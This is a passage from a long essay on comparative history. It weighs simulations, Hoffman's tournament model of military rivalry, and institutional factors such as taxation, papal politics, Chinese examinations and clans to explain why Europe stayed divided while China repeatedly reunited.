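Scheidel says that geography "nudged" Europe towards division without determining the outcome. In his account, the environment and the growth of states interacted in ways that made path dependence ever stronger. Weak kings had to bargain with nobles and cities, which became harder to subdue as a result, and by the sixteenth century a conqueror also faced several well-organised states. This would explain why Justinian's task looks difficult and Napoleon's even harder, although the terrain had not changed.

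### Rome in the simulation

The fractured-land simulation is a separate test of this account. Its baseline runs never produce a Roman Empire, so Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues added some of Rome's advantages to see whether one would appear.

Making the land around the Mediterranean more productive in the simulation, to represent the favourable climate, produced slightly larger states there but nothing like Rome. Giving Rome a military advantage instead, to represent the view that Roman culture was unusually warlike, also failed to produce such an empire. Combining the two changes produced larger Mediterranean empires, though these did not regularly expand beyond the Alps.

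These results fit Scheidel's view that Rome needed several advantages at once. Because each simulated conquest makes the next one easier, a rich region with a better army can probably build a lead that neither advantage would produce alone.

But the runs leave out two of the advantages that Scheidel considers most important. Every simulated state gets the full resources of the land it conquers, so all of them draw on conquered peoples as well as Rome did. And none can command the sea as Rome did, because water weakens every state that it divides. It would be useful to rerun the simulation with only Rome able to move its armies freely by sea. Judging by Bennett's model, this could make a large difference. *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories* includes the large, fast and reliable ships of the Mediterranean among the developments that the model needed to reproduce the actual history.

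Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also started one set of runs from the map of 250 CE, when Rome still dominated Europe and the Han empire had split into three kingdoms, and again let states collapse at random. Europe started out more united than China, but over time China tended to become the more united of the two. Whenever the Roman state collapsed, no other state restored it, while China consolidated again after every collapse.

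In another set, Europe began with a state the size and shape of Charlemagne's empire, and China began as seven separate regions. China still ended up more united every time.

These simulation runs support Scheidel's claim that a second Rome was very unlikely, but they make some of the causes he gives look less necessary. The simulated Europe has no Church, no nobles and no memory of earlier borders, and it still fails to rebuild an empire. The Church and the nobles may have reinforced Europe's division without being needed to cause it.

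### Objections to verbal counterfactuals

Turchin accepts Scheidel's broader argument about the steppe but objects to his method. He believes counterfactuals are reliable only when they rest on explicit mathematical models, because a verbal argument does not show exactly how its assumptions lead to its conclusion.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Scheidel examines seven periods when someone might have rebuilt an empire, and finds success unlikely in each. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 10 percent chance and that the chances were independent. The probability that at least one would succeed is

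1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

so a new empire would have been slightly more likely than not. If each chance were 3 percent, the probability would be only about 19 percent. Words like "unlikely" cover both cases. Scheidel's conclusion that Europe's division was robust therefore requires the individual chances to be very low, or the same obstacles to have stood in the way each time. His account of weak taxation and entrenched rivals is an argument for shared obstacles, but it doesn't put a number on them.

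Koyama agrees that this kind of history is "more of an art than a science", since there is no second Europe for comparison. He also thinks explicit models help, but one of his examples shows their limits. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel used a standard model of competitive markets to argue that railways contributed little to American growth. Hornbeck and Rotemberg later relaxed one of its assumptions and found that railways were much more important. A model makes its assumptions easier to examine, but they can still be wrong. The models of Eurasia have the same problem, since Bennett's produces very large states across medieval Europe and the fractured-land simulation does not.

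Other critics say that Scheidel's second rule is too strict, because small changes often have important later effects. Koyama cites a 2020 review by the historian Peter Thonemann as an example of the complaint that Scheidel underestimates the chance that events could have gone differently. For instance, if Charles Martel had lost in 732, his grandson Charlemagne might never have built the Frankish empire, and nobody knows what would have replaced it. Koyama replies that a different eighth century would not refute Scheidel, who claims only that a centralised European empire was unlikely and became less likely over time, and he thinks Scheidel shows this.

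Koyama's own reservation is more serious. Scheidel studies how Europe's history could have gone differently much more thoroughly than he does China's, so whether China could have stayed divided remains an open question.

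## Hoffman's tournament model

The tournament model starts with Europe already divided. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman (2012) asks why Europeans improved gunpowder weapons faster than anyone else. The Chinese had invented gunpowder, and Japanese, Indian and Ottoman armies used it skillfully. But by 1800 Europeans had the best guns, forts and armed ships, and had conquered about 35 percent of the globe.

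Hoffman thinks Kennedy's answer, that Europe's states competed with one another, leaves too much unexplained. Eighteenth-century India also had rival states, constant war and a busy market for weapons, yet most of the new weapons and tactics its armies adopted came from Europe. Hoffman built his model to find out which kind of competition improves weapons. He also worked out when two rivals will keep fighting and when one will give up, which bears more directly on how a region stays divided.

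### Two rulers and a prize

In the model, two rulers each decide whether to prepare for war. The winner gets a prize worth P, which may be territory, trade or glory, and the loser gets nothing. A ruler who takes part pays a fixed cost, b, to set up an army, a navy and a tax system, and then chooses how many resources, z, to put into the war. Each unit costs c₁ for ruler 1 and c₂ for ruler 2, where c₂ is at least as large as c₁. These costs are political, because higher taxes and conscription can provoke revolts, and nobles resist giving up revenue.

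Ruler 1 wins with probability z₁/(z₁ + z₂), the formula that the fractured-land simulation uses on flat ground. His expected gain from fighting is therefore

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

Each ruler picks the amount that brings him the largest expected gain, given what the other is spending. If both fight, their total spending is

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

and ruler 1 wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Ruler 2 has the higher costs and so the worse prospects. His expected gain works out at P × [c₁/(c₁ + c₂)]² − b, and he will fight only if this is at least zero. That gives the condition for war:

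P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

If the prize is worth less than this but more than b, ruler 1 arms, ruler 2 does not, and ruler 1 takes the prize without a battle. Hoffman calls this outcome peace, though it is also a simple form of hegemony.

With a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 20, the model gives these results:

| Political costs | Prize needed for war | Each ruler's spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
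| 1 and 1 | 80 | 25 | Both fight, with even chances |
| 1 and 1.5 | 125 | 0 | Ruler 2 stays out and ruler 1 takes the prize |
| 4 and 4 | 80 | 6.25 | Both fight, with even chances |

In the second row, ruler 2 stays home. If he fought, he would raise 16 units against ruler 1's 24 and win 40 percent of the time, but on average he would end up 4 worse off. Ruler 1 gains 80 when ruler 2 stays home, but would gain only 16 on average from a war.

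The third row has the same ratio of costs as the first, so both rulers still fight. But resources cost four times as much, so the rulers raise only a quarter as many. Hoffman uses this case to explain why India had plenty of war without much military spending. India's new states struggled to get revenue away from local elites, and quarrels over succession made victory worth less.

### Learning by fighting

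Spending matters because in the model weapons improve through use. Each unit of resources gives a ruler one chance at a random improvement of size x, somewhere between 0 and a limit, a, which stands for the most that existing knowledge allows. If F(x) is the probability that a single try yields an improvement no larger than x, the probability that the best of Z tries is no larger than x is

F(x)^Z

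More tries therefore make a large improvement more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that improvements of every size up to the limit are equally likely. The best of Z tries averages Z/(Z + 1) of the limit, which is 80 percent after 4 tries, 90 percent after 9 and 98 percent after 49. Spending brings large gains at first and very small ones later, which is why Hoffman thinks it mattered that gunpowder weapons were fairly new. Mounted archery dated back to about 800 BCE, and armies had long since exhausted most of its potential.

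Sustained improvement thus requires frequent war, heavy spending, enemies against whom guns are effective, and cheap access to the newest weapons. Hoffman argues that only western Europe met all four conditions throughout the early modern period, roughly 1500 to 1800.

### What keeps a rivalry going

A rivalry lasts only if the two sides' political costs stay fairly close. In the example above, ruler 2 drops out once his costs are about 24 percent higher than his rival's. A lower fixed cost lets the rivalry survive a wider gap. If the fixed cost b were 10 instead of 20, ruler 2 would keep fighting until his costs were more than twice his rival's. The fixed cost tends to be low where rivals are close together, because a ruler can attack a neighbour without building a great fleet. It also tends to be low where rivals already have dockyards and tax offices.

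In Boulding's model, by contrast, distance protects the weaker state. The two models are compatible because distance can help a state survive while nearness gives its ruler a reason to keep arming. Hoffman's equations deal only with the arming. A ruler who loses or stays out forfeits the prize, but his country survives into the next reign, when his successor faces the same choice. In the fractured-land simulation, each conquest makes the next one easier, but Hoffman's equations include no such effect. They can't explain why the winners of Europe's wars did not absorb the losers.

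Copying helps keep rivals evenly matched. Hoffman assumes that each new pair of rulers starts with the best weapons of the previous reign, whichever side had them first. European states spied on one another and hired one another's soldiers and gunmakers, so a victory rarely brought a lasting technical lead. AI factions that could copy each other's advances might also stay evenly matched, though Hoffman does not make that comparison.

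Some advances were hard to copy even within Europe. In the eighteenth century a Swiss cannon maker perfected a way of boring cannon out of solid metal, which made them more accurate. When France's ally Spain wanted the method, he arranged to bring in a team of trained workers, who faced heavy penalties if they quit. Moving such a team to India or China would have been much harder, so Hoffman expects distant powers to have fallen further behind.

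Political advantages spread even less easily. Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, extended the model so that rulers can also learn to lower their political costs, usually by striking bargains over taxes with nobles and other elites. French kings sent shipwrights to report on the British navy, but they did not want to create a parliament with Britain's powers over taxation and borrowing. The extended model predicts that gaps in political costs will widen until only a few great powers are still fighting. Turchin, in his review *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, notes that the number of independent European states did fall, from more than 500 to around 30 between 1450 and 1914. Easy copying of weapons may have kept the surviving states evenly matched, but it did not prevent the others from disappearing.

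### Evidence from Europe

The main European powers were at war 71 percent of the time, on average, between 1550 and 1600, and 29 percent of the time between 1750 and 1800. War took 40 to 80 percent of their budgets. In the History News Network interview *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman says Louis XIV spent less than 2 percent of his tax revenue on the palace at Versailles. Kings also risked little themselves. Between 1500 and 1790, no major European monarch lost his throne through defeat in a foreign war.

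Weapons meanwhile became better and cheaper. A French infantryman's effective rate of fire rose at least sixfold between 1600 and 1750, as flintlocks replaced matchlocks and bayonets replaced pikes. In England and France, cannon, muskets and pistols became cheaper relative to other manufactured goods. Hoffman estimates from these prices that productivity in weapons manufacture grew by about 0.6 percent a year between the late fourteenth and late eighteenth centuries. Productivity in major sectors of preindustrial economies typically grew by 0.1 percent a year or less. Over a century, growth of 0.6 percent a year compounds to a gain of 82 percent, compared with about 10 percent for growth of 0.1 percent a year.

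European wars became less frequent over part of this period, so the frequency of war can't explain the improvement by itself. Spending is a more likely explanation. England's central government collected about 10 grams of silver per person in 1578 and 180 grams in 1776, while the figure for China rose only from about 6 grams to 8.

However, taxes are weak evidence for the model's political costs, which nobody can observe directly. A ruler might tax lightly because his subjects resist, but also because the prize is small or his enemies are weak. Hoffman has no tax figures for India and infers high political costs there from rulers' struggles with local elites.

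The war records of the Ottoman Empire and Russia provide a rough check on the model. In the eighteenth century the Ottomans raised less in taxes than their main European enemies, while Russia's rulers could conscript huge numbers of serfs. The Ottomans lost 7 of their 23 wars between 1500 and 1699 and 5 of 9 in the following century. Over the same periods, Russia lost 4 of 11 and then 2 of 17. Both changes are in the direction the model predicts, but with so few wars, either could be due to chance.

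The value of the prize is just as hard to determine. Daudin (2016) points out in his review, *Why did Europe conquer the World?*, that Hoffman treats the Ottomans and their European enemies as competing for the same prize, but argues elsewhere that European monarchs especially valued glory. Daudin finds the historical comparisons convincing and the formal model more of a distraction. His criticism of the model seems too harsh, since it explains why constant war in India need not have produced much innovation. But because both the prize and the costs are open to interpretation, the model can fit many different histories.

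### China, nomads and Andrade's objection

China is a useful test because it fought about as often as western Europe did. It was at war with foreign enemies for 56 percent of the time between 1500 and 1799, compared with 52 percent for France and 53 percent for England. Without wars against nomads, China's figure drops to 3 percent. Hoffman argues that guns were of little use against nomads, so China's rulers relied on mounted archers. Unity also discouraged other wars, because an emperor of all China had no neighbour of similar size and would have paid a very high fixed cost to fight a distant power.

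Andrade (2016), a historian of Chinese warfare, disputes most of this in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*. He finds that imperial armies used guns against nomads with considerable success from the fourteenth century on, and that officials designed shorter, faster-firing guns for horsemen. Southern armies, which faced enemies on foot, relied on infantry with muskets and cannon. The general Qi Jiguang wrote in 1560 about musketeers taking turns to keep up continuous fire, about forty years before the technique appeared in the Low Countries.

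Another weakness of the 3 percent figure is that it covers only foreign wars, so it leaves out rebellions, campaigns against pirates and wars between successive dynasties. Andrade finds that Chinese gunpowder weapons improved fastest when such wars were common, from 1350 to 1450 and from 1550 to 1683. Progress slowed between these periods, and again from about 1760 to 1839, when the Qing had few serious enemies. In his view, China fell significantly behind Europe only in the eighteenth century.

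Andrade also doubts that China's size slowed the spread of weapons. In 1522 Chinese officials captured Portuguese guns in the south and shipped them 1,500 miles north, and by 1523 Beijing was making similar ones. He adds that Hoffman's evidence that guns were more expensive in China is two prices from one northern source, written when guns were scarce. The fall in English and French prices does not depend on that comparison.

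These objections badly damage Hoffman's account of China, but they support his central idea. Chinese weapons improved when rulers had dangerous rivals and stagnated when one dynasty had none. Andrade's main objection is that the level of warfare may be enough to explain this, without any conditions about small states, nomads or political costs. The gun developed in the thirteenth century, during wars among the Southern Song, the Mongols and two other large states. If Andrade is right, weapons improve wherever rivals are dangerous, whatever their size.

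### How Japan's tournament ended

Sixteenth-century Japan met Hoffman's conditions about as well as Europe did. Rival warlords fought close to one another, raised large armies and used firearms heavily after they arrived in 1543. But three successive warlords, Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu, ended the contest by bringing the country under one ruler, and Ieyasu's family governed it as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1867.

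Japan's unifiers had to do more than win battles, because a defeated lord could wait for a chance at revenge. Nobunaga tried to destroy his enemies. Hideyoshi won over many of those he had beaten by leaving them extensive powers in their own lands. The Tokugawa shoguns then made the lords either live in Edo, now Tokyo, or leave their families there as hostages. Hoffman interprets this requirement as raising the fixed cost of rebellion, while the lords' local powers gave them a reason to support the regime.

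Hideyoshi also tried to continue the contest abroad by invading Korea in 1592 and 1597, hoping to go on to China. He lacked the large navy he needed, and the Japanese withdrew soon after he died. His successors had nobody to fight at home, and fighting anyone else was expensive. Innovation in firearms stopped, and taxes fell as a share of farm output. The shoguns disarmed the population but kept their own guns and required the lords to have them too, so Hoffman rejects the popular story that the shoguns gave up guns.

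Japan is good evidence that improvement in weapons depends on rivalry, but it also shows that nothing in the tournament keeps the rivalry going. Neighbours in Japan with similar weapons and resources fought until one ruled the rest, so Hoffman needs a separate explanation for why this didn't happen in Europe.

### Why Europe had no Tokugawa

Part of Hoffman's explanation is that a conqueror usually could not hold a large country. A king could absorb a small neighbour or a border province, but he could not occupy every town in a kingdom the size of France, or send troops quickly enough to put down every revolt. Conquerors could hold a large country if they had overwhelming force and local allies, or if they could take over a working administration, as the Manchus did in China.

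Hoffman also considered whether European kings spared one another because so many of them were related. He examined 595 war outcomes from 1500 to 1789 and found no clear difference in how likely defeated rulers were to keep their thrones between the great powers of western Europe and those elsewhere in Eurasia. Kinship therefore does not seem to explain why winners left losers in place.

His deeper explanation goes back to the fall of Rome. For centuries afterward, western Europe had no strong states with permanent taxes, so war leaders had to persuade men to risk their lives without a treasury to pay them. Anyone who stayed home would still be protected by those who fought.

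Hoffman compares this to an experiment in which ten people receive $20 each and can put any part of it into a common fund. Every dollar in the fund pays 30 cents to each player. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with $60, but any single player does better by contributing nothing. In a typical experiment, players might contribute about $10 at first and less than $2 by the tenth round. Contributions usually rise if players can punish those who contribute little.

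War bands that punished cowards and hated outsiders would have had an advantage, and other bands would have copied them. Hoffman calls this cultural evolution, meaning the spread of beliefs and preferences as people imitate what succeeds. His best modern example is the Turkana, about half a million herders in East Africa with no central authority. Their raiding parties typically number about 250 men, most of whom are neither relatives nor everyday companions, and the community shames, beats or fines deserters. He estimates that such habits could have spread through western Europe within 500 to 1,000 years, leaving it split among hostile groups that no ruler could easily unite.

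The popes made unification harder still by turning cities, nobles and the Normans against the German emperors. In China, Qin learned during two centuries of war to raise taxes and troops on a scale its rivals could not match. The Qin and Han dynasties then drew local elites into government service, which gave them a stake in the empire's survival. Hoffman attributes both outcomes to path dependence and says that Europe's path was in no way predetermined.

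In the History News Network interview, Hoffman suggests that China might have stayed divided if the Mongols had never invaded, and that Europe might have had a dominant power if Charlemagne's empire had stayed intact for another generation. The empire outlasted Charlemagne by almost thirty years, so he presumably means a generation beyond that. Scheidel doubts that better luck with heirs would have been enough to produce one.

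### Hoffman's case against geography

Hoffman denies that physical geography was the ultimate cause of Europe's division, although he accepts that Switzerland could not have stayed independent without the Alps. His argument from mountain counts is weak because it ignores where the mountains are. His argument about coasts is stronger. He agrees that Europe's coastline is more irregular than China's. By one measure, a straight line between two points on land has a 41 percent chance of crossing the shoreline in Europe and a 6 percent chance in China. But he argues that if peninsulas naturally became states, Italy should have united long before 1870 and Iberia should be one country today.

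He also rejects the idea that the sea kept armies out, noting that invaders succeeded in England eight times between 1066 and 1485. Yet England was still a separate kingdom after all eight. The Channel may have done more to stop a ruler from merging the lands on either side than to stop armies from landing.

Scheidel (2017) finds this part of the book the least convincing. In his review, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, he praises the tournament model and agrees that rugged terrain and coastlines do not explain Europe's division. But he thinks Hoffman goes too far in dismissing geography, because western Europe was sheltered from the steppe, a shelter to which Turchin also attributes Europe's division. Scheidel also doubts that European kings loved glory more than Genghis Khan or Hideyoshi did, and argues that intense war makes any society that survives it warlike.

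Hoffman replies that the steppe argument reverses cause and effect. Large states tend to expand until they reach dry land where only herders and raiders can live, so he treats the nomad threat as a result of China's size. A single European empire would also have had the Mongols and Tatars on its eastern frontier. This is a fair point about Europe, but it does not work for early China. Qin and its neighbours built walls near the steppe before China was unified, so the threat was there before the empire.

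His cultural explanation has to account for why long wars left Europe divided but united China and Japan. Hoffman's answer is that Europe went for centuries without a state strong enough to unite it. But he also says that hostile groups and the papacy kept such a state from dominating Europe, so part of the explanation is circular. Heath (2018), in her review *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, makes the related criticism that his idea of culture is better suited to explaining how societies reproduce themselves than how they change.

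The fractured-land simulation suggests that popes and warrior culture may only have reinforced a division that terrain was already producing. That would fit Eloranta's view, in his 2016 review *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, that Hoffman's framework complements geographic explanations. The contrast in taxation is probably the most promising part of Hoffman's account. Qin could pay for conquest and then govern what it conquered, while Charlemagne's heirs had to rely on nobles who lived off their own land.

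## Church, taxes and officials: the institutional explanations

Charlemagne's heirs had to rely on their nobles because the Roman tax system had been disappearing for centuries. Koyama, following the historian Chris Wickham, explains that it died out in the western kingdoms, while each new Chinese dynasty managed to restore a land tax.

*Social Organizations and Political Institutions* (Mokyr and Tabellini 2023) gives several reasons why western kings could not easily revive the Roman system. The kings rewarded warriors with land instead of wages, and then depended on those warriors to supply troops. Trade and output had fallen so far that there was little to tax, while heavy cavalry made each soldier more expensive. Visigothic Spain and Anglo-Saxon England could not field armies of more than 5,000 men, whereas Rome had sent about 40,000 to subdue Gaul and Britain.

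Small armies explain why Europe had no large empire better than they explain why particular states survived. In the ninth century, battles involving little more than 10,000 men could decide who ruled whole kingdoms. A king could conquer a neighbour, but he could not pay enough soldiers and officials to keep adding conquests.

In China, revenue fell sharply after the Han dynasty collapsed, but rulers never stopped taxing farmland. Even the regimes that divided the country in the fourth and early fifth centuries kept enough officials to collect taxes and control local strongmen. By about 1000, the Song dynasty had an army of perhaps more than a million men and collected four or five times as much revenue as Rome had at its peak.

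These surviving taxes and officials help explain why China reunited much faster in reality than in the fractured-land simulation. The steppe may partly explain why the taxes survived. According to Koyama, war with the nomads kept China's central armies from disintegrating completely when dynasties fell, and a central army needs revenue.

### Bargaining with nobles, towns and assemblies

A European king without regular taxes depended on others for soldiers and money. Under feudal agreements, a lord granted land and protection, and his vassal owed him military service and advice. If the lord broke the agreement, the vassal could lawfully resist him. Kings also raised money by selling towns and other groups immunities, or exemptions from some royal powers. From the twelfth century on, they summoned representatives of these groups to assemblies, often to ask for money. By the end of the fifteenth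 century, Europe's main principalities had at least twenty-five assemblies. Mokyr and Tabellini point out that kings usually called assemblies when royal power was weak, such as during a war or after a disputed succession.

These bargains divided power within each kingdom, which is different from dividing Europe among kingdoms. They probably made empires harder to build, since a ruler who acquired a new country also took on its privileges and assembly. They also made kings safer at home. Koyama says bargaining with nobles reduced revolts, coups and assassinations over time. Assemblies may therefore have kept Europe divided mainly by making its medium-sized kingdoms more durable.

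### Popes against emperors

In *Tilly Goes to Church*, Grzymala-Busse (2024) argues that medieval popes deliberately kept Germany and Italy divided. The Hohenstaufen emperors, who ruled the Holy Roman Empire for most of 1138–1254, tried to control both northern Italy and Sicily. If they had succeeded, they would have surrounded the pope's lands.

Popes had several ways to fight back. They could excommunicate an emperor, which released his subjects from their loyalty, but this was unreliable. Henry IV's nobles began to desert him when he was excommunicated in 1076, but his princes stayed loyal when it happened again in 1080. Money and allies worked better. Innocent IV sold the English king Henry III the right to invade Sicily for 90,000 pounds. Henry failed to pay, so the papacy turned to a French prince, Charles of Anjou, and the Hohenstaufen line ended in defeat in 1268. Popes also used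 legal arguments. In 1202 Innocent III declared that every king was an emperor in his own kingdom, which denied the emperor any authority over other kings.

While the emperors were fighting in Italy, princes and cities at home took over many imperial powers. Popes treated less threatening rulers much better. They supported the kings of France until the late thirteenth century, backed Spanish unification and mostly left English politics alone. In effect, they organised a balancing coalition against Europe's strongest ruler.

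To test this argument, Grzymala-Busse divided western Christian Europe into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres and followed them from 1000 to 1800. She counted the state borders that crossed each square, so a square entirely inside one state scored zero. She also counted papal conflicts over five-year periods, including wars that popes led or paid others to fight, crusades against their political enemies, and attempts to depose rulers. She compared each square with itself over time and controlled for changes that affected every square at once. Terrain and soil stay the same, so differences in them cannot produce the result by themselves.

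Between 1000 and 1350, each additional papal conflict was associated with about 0.14 more borders in a square. Controlling for parliaments, cities, self-governing towns and inheritance by the eldest son raised the figure to 0.21. Squares without conflicts averaged about two borders, and by the higher estimate, roughly five conflicts were associated with one more. The link was much stronger inside the Holy Roman Empire than outside. Parliaments were associated with fewer borders, which fits the idea that assemblies helped hold kingdoms together.

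The results for other periods are harder to interpret. Between 1450 and 1750 the link looks stronger, at about 0.5, but Grzymala-Busse cannot separate it from the Reformation, because nearly all papal conflicts by then involved the religion of a territory. For the full eight centuries she estimates more than three extra borders per conflict, but from only 456 observations. The medieval results use 1,650 and seem more trustworthy.

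Grzymala-Busse gives three reasons to doubt that popes simply picked fights in places that were already divided. Popes said openly that they were trying to stop the emperors, whom they saw as their greatest threat. The empire broke up only after papal efforts intensified in the late twelfth century. And popes usually left weak rulers on the edges of Europe alone, or helped them.

These are good reasons to think that popes did not choose their enemies because they were weak, but they don't rule out a common cause. An emperor who marched into Italy could have both provoked the pope and left the German princes unsupervised, and the princes might have gained power even if the pope had done nothing.

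Grzymala-Busse also finds no clear link between borders and wars among secular rulers in the Middle Ages, but she measured these wars more crudely than papal conflict. She counted papal conflicts over five years, but for secular wars she recorded only whether any fighting took place in the previous 150 years, so she could have missed a real effect.

### Examinations, script and the ideal of unity

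Chinese emperors faced no independent Church, and they gradually built a body of officials who had little power of their own. The best-known part of this system was the *keju*, the civil service examination. It is central to the economist Yasheng Huang's book *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), in which EAST stands for exams, autocracy, stability and technology. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor (2023), Huang describes the *keju* as a massive standardised test on classical Confucian texts.

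*A Civilization of Exams*, Lawfare's review of Huang's book, uses the fall of Qin to illustrate the problem the examination solved. Qin's strict penalties for lateness may have made sense in a small kingdom, but they made no allowance for floods in a large empire, and they helped set off the revolt that destroyed the dynasty. Huang believes the examination let later emperors govern a large and varied population without the country breaking apart.

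Other rules kept officials from building up local power. Mokyr and Tabellini explain that from the Sui dynasty on, county magistrates could not serve in their county of birth, and later they could not stay in any county for more than three years. Violence in the period between the Tang and Song dynasties wiped out the great aristocratic families, which left government to professional officials. An official who wanted to break away had no estate, army or family following in the place he governed, whereas a European duke often had all three.

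However, the examination system was neither necessary nor sufficient for unity. The Han dynasty ruled for about four centuries without it. The Tang had it, and their empire still broke up. The Song developed it much further but lost the north, and the Mongols reunited the country in 1279. Examinations explain more convincingly why governors under later dynasties rarely founded their own states.

When Qin unified China, it standardised writing along with weights, measures, coins, laws and the calendar. The historian Yuri Pines, whom Mokyr and Tabellini cite, regards these reforms as a model that later dynasties could follow. With a common script, people who could not understand each other's speech could read the same orders, so a new dynasty could use officials from any region. But Europe's clergy and scholars also shared a written language, Latin, and this did not unite their rulers.

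Pines also emphasises the belief that peace required a single ruler. This belief is older than the empire. When China was still divided among warring states, the philosopher Mencius argued that stability depended on unity. Later dynasties gained legitimacy by keeping the country united. As a result, Pines argues, periods of division were unstable and had to end in renewed centralisation. A ruler who held only half of China would presumably have found it hard to accept a permanent border, because that meant giving up his claim to be the legitimate emperor.

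The ideal did not always have this effect. The Song and the Liao coexisted for more than 150 years. Europeans also had an ideal of universal empire, inherited from Rome, but the papacy spent two centuries fighting the emperors who tried to achieve it.

### Why a strong ruler might favour commoners

*A Theory of Power Structure and Institutional Compatibility* (Roland, Jia and Xie, 2021) uses a model to explain why opening government to commoners could make an absolute ruler safer. The model has a ruler, an elite (lords in Europe, officials in China), the common people, and a challenger who may try to overturn the existing order.

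In normal times the elite receives an amount a and the people receive βa, where β is between 0 and 1. A higher β means the people are closer to the elite in rights and power. If the people desert the ruler and he survives anyway, he lets them keep only a fraction, γ, of what they had. A low γ represents a ruler with strong absolute power. Without any support, he survives with probability p.

Supporting the ruler during a challenge costs the people a random amount, x, which leaves them with βa − x. If they desert him, they keep βa when he falls but only γβa when he survives. They therefore support him if

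x ≤ p(1 − γ)βa

The people have more to lose by deserting when they start with more and when a surviving ruler can take more away. If the elite expects the people to stay loyal, it stays loyal too, and the challenger does not act.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10, p is 0.5, and x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10. The chances that the ruler's regime survives are:

| Ruler's power | Unequal society, β = 0.2 | More equal society, β = 0.8 |
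|---|---|---|
| Weak, γ = 0.8 | 51% | 54% |
| Strong, γ = 0.2 | 54% | 66% |

Giving the people a larger share takes 6 units from either ruler, but it raises the strong ruler's chances by 12 points and the weak ruler's by only 3. Roland and colleagues use this difference to explain why China combined powerful emperors with fairly open access to office, while Europe combined weaker kings with a hereditary nobility.

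King John of England illustrates the weak ruler's problem. In May 1215 he gave Londoners the right to elect their own mayor, hoping to win their support against his rebellious barons. By June, discontented citizens had joined the barons in forcing him to accept Magna Carta, and he had little power to take back the rights he had given the city.

Roland and colleagues also consider what happens if a secure ruler can use his position to increase both his own power and the people's share. This provides a specific mechanism for path dependence, because two regions that start out only slightly different can then move far apart, one towards stable autocracy and the other towards weaker rulers and more frequent upheaval.

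Their evidence is mixed. Rulers were generally less likely to be deposed in China than in Europe between 800 and 1400, as the model predicts. Europe also had more wars between 900 and 1700, but this is weak support. A region with many states has more rulers who can go to war with each other, so the higher number of wars may be a result of division.

The model has a more basic limitation as an explanation of unity. It can explain why a dynasty that ruled all of China might last a long time, but not why another dynasty reunited the same territory after it fell.

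### Clans and corporations

Mokyr and Tabellini focus on how ordinary people cooperated, rather than on rulers and elites. Their paper previews *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), a book they wrote with the economic historian Avner Greif. In both regions, medieval governments left schooling, poor relief and the settling of disputes largely to other organisations. In China these were usually clans, groups of families that claimed descent from the same male ancestor. In Europe they were more often corporations, which here means associations of unrelated people with a common purpose, such as guilds, monasteries, universities and self-governing towns.

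The Church also helped cause this difference. Between the sixth and eleventh centuries it discouraged adoption, remarriage and marriage between cousins, which weakened large kin groups. People then had to look outside their families for help.

Corporations mattered for political unity because some controlled territory. A self-governing town had its own courts, taxes and often soldiers, so an emperor had to bargain with it or defeat it. A Chinese clan usually shared its district with other clans and divided its land among all the sons in each generation, so even a powerful clan could not form a separate state. Clans also helped the state collect taxes and care for the poor.

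The timing in Europe is consistent with this argument. The number of European states that controlled at least one city rose from about 20 in the twelfth century to almost 50 in the fourteenth, while corporations were spreading. Grzymala-Busse also found that in medieval Europe, map squares with self-governing towns had more borders. But towns could most easily win independence where rulers were already weak, so some of that link must exist because division helped towns become self-governing.

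Mokyr and Tabellini argue that the political difference between China and Europe came first, and that clans in China and corporations in Europe amplified it rather than caused it. In a 2026 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth*, Mokyr credits geography for the original difference and refers to Koyama's work on it.

### Which came first

Dates alone rule out several institutions as the original cause of either pattern.

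| Institution | When it took shape | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Qin's officials, taxes and standard script | By 206 BCE | China was uniting for the first time |
| Loss of Roman taxes in the West | Fifth to seventh centuries | The western empire was breaking up |
| Chinese examinations | From 587, and most fully under the Song | Qin and Han had ruled a united China |
| Clans as a major form of organisation in China | From the Song on | The Sui and Tang had reunited China |
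| Independent papacy | 1059 to 1122 | Charlemagne's empire had broken up |
| European assemblies of towns and nobles | Mostly twelfth to fourteenth centuries | Europe had many kingdoms |

Only the factors in the first two rows are early enough to have helped produce the original contrast. Even these were partly results of earlier events, since Qin built its administration while fighting its rivals, and invasions did much to destroy Rome's. The strongest institutional explanation is still that taxation survived in China but not in western Europe, because this difference arose before the Sui reunification and every later attempt to rebuild Rome.

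Christianity was compatible with imperial rule in Russia and in Byzantium (the eastern Roman Empire after the fall of the West), where emperors controlled the Church. Scheidel, quoted by Koyama, concludes that a church was more likely to interfere with state formation where rulers were less able to control elites, coerce rivals and collect taxes. Christianity alone therefore did not divide Europe; the Church also had to be outside any ruler's control.

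Western history supports the same conclusion. In the middle of the eleventh century the emperor Henry III effectively appointed four popes. Reformers took advantage of the power vacuum after his death in 1056, and in 1059 they gave the choice of pope to the cardinals. The papacy thus became independent when imperial authority was weak, and then used its independence to weaken the emperors further. Grzymala-Busse's evidence concerns the second step, and can't show whether a stronger empire would have kept the popes under control.

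Byzantium also shows the limits of explanations based on taxes and officials. It had both, as well as an obedient Church, yet it lost most of the territory Justinian had reconquered. Good institutions could make an empire easier to rebuild, but they could not make up for having too few soldiers to fight its many enemies.

Later institutions seem to have mattered more for keeping each pattern in place. Roland and colleagues cite a study by Bai and Jia, who found that abolishing the civil service examination in 1905 led to more revolutionary activity against the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912. More than a thousand years after the Sui introduced it, the examination had apparently still given ambitious commoners a reason to support the regime.

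Europe's division outlasted the papal power that had deepened it. The papacy lost much of its political strength in the fourteenth century, after its conflict with Philip IV of France, and the popes lived at Avignon under French influence from 1309 to 1376. Germany and Italy still stayed divided until the nineteenth century, because princes and cities had gained powers that they would have lost under a strong emperor.

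## Strategy and chance

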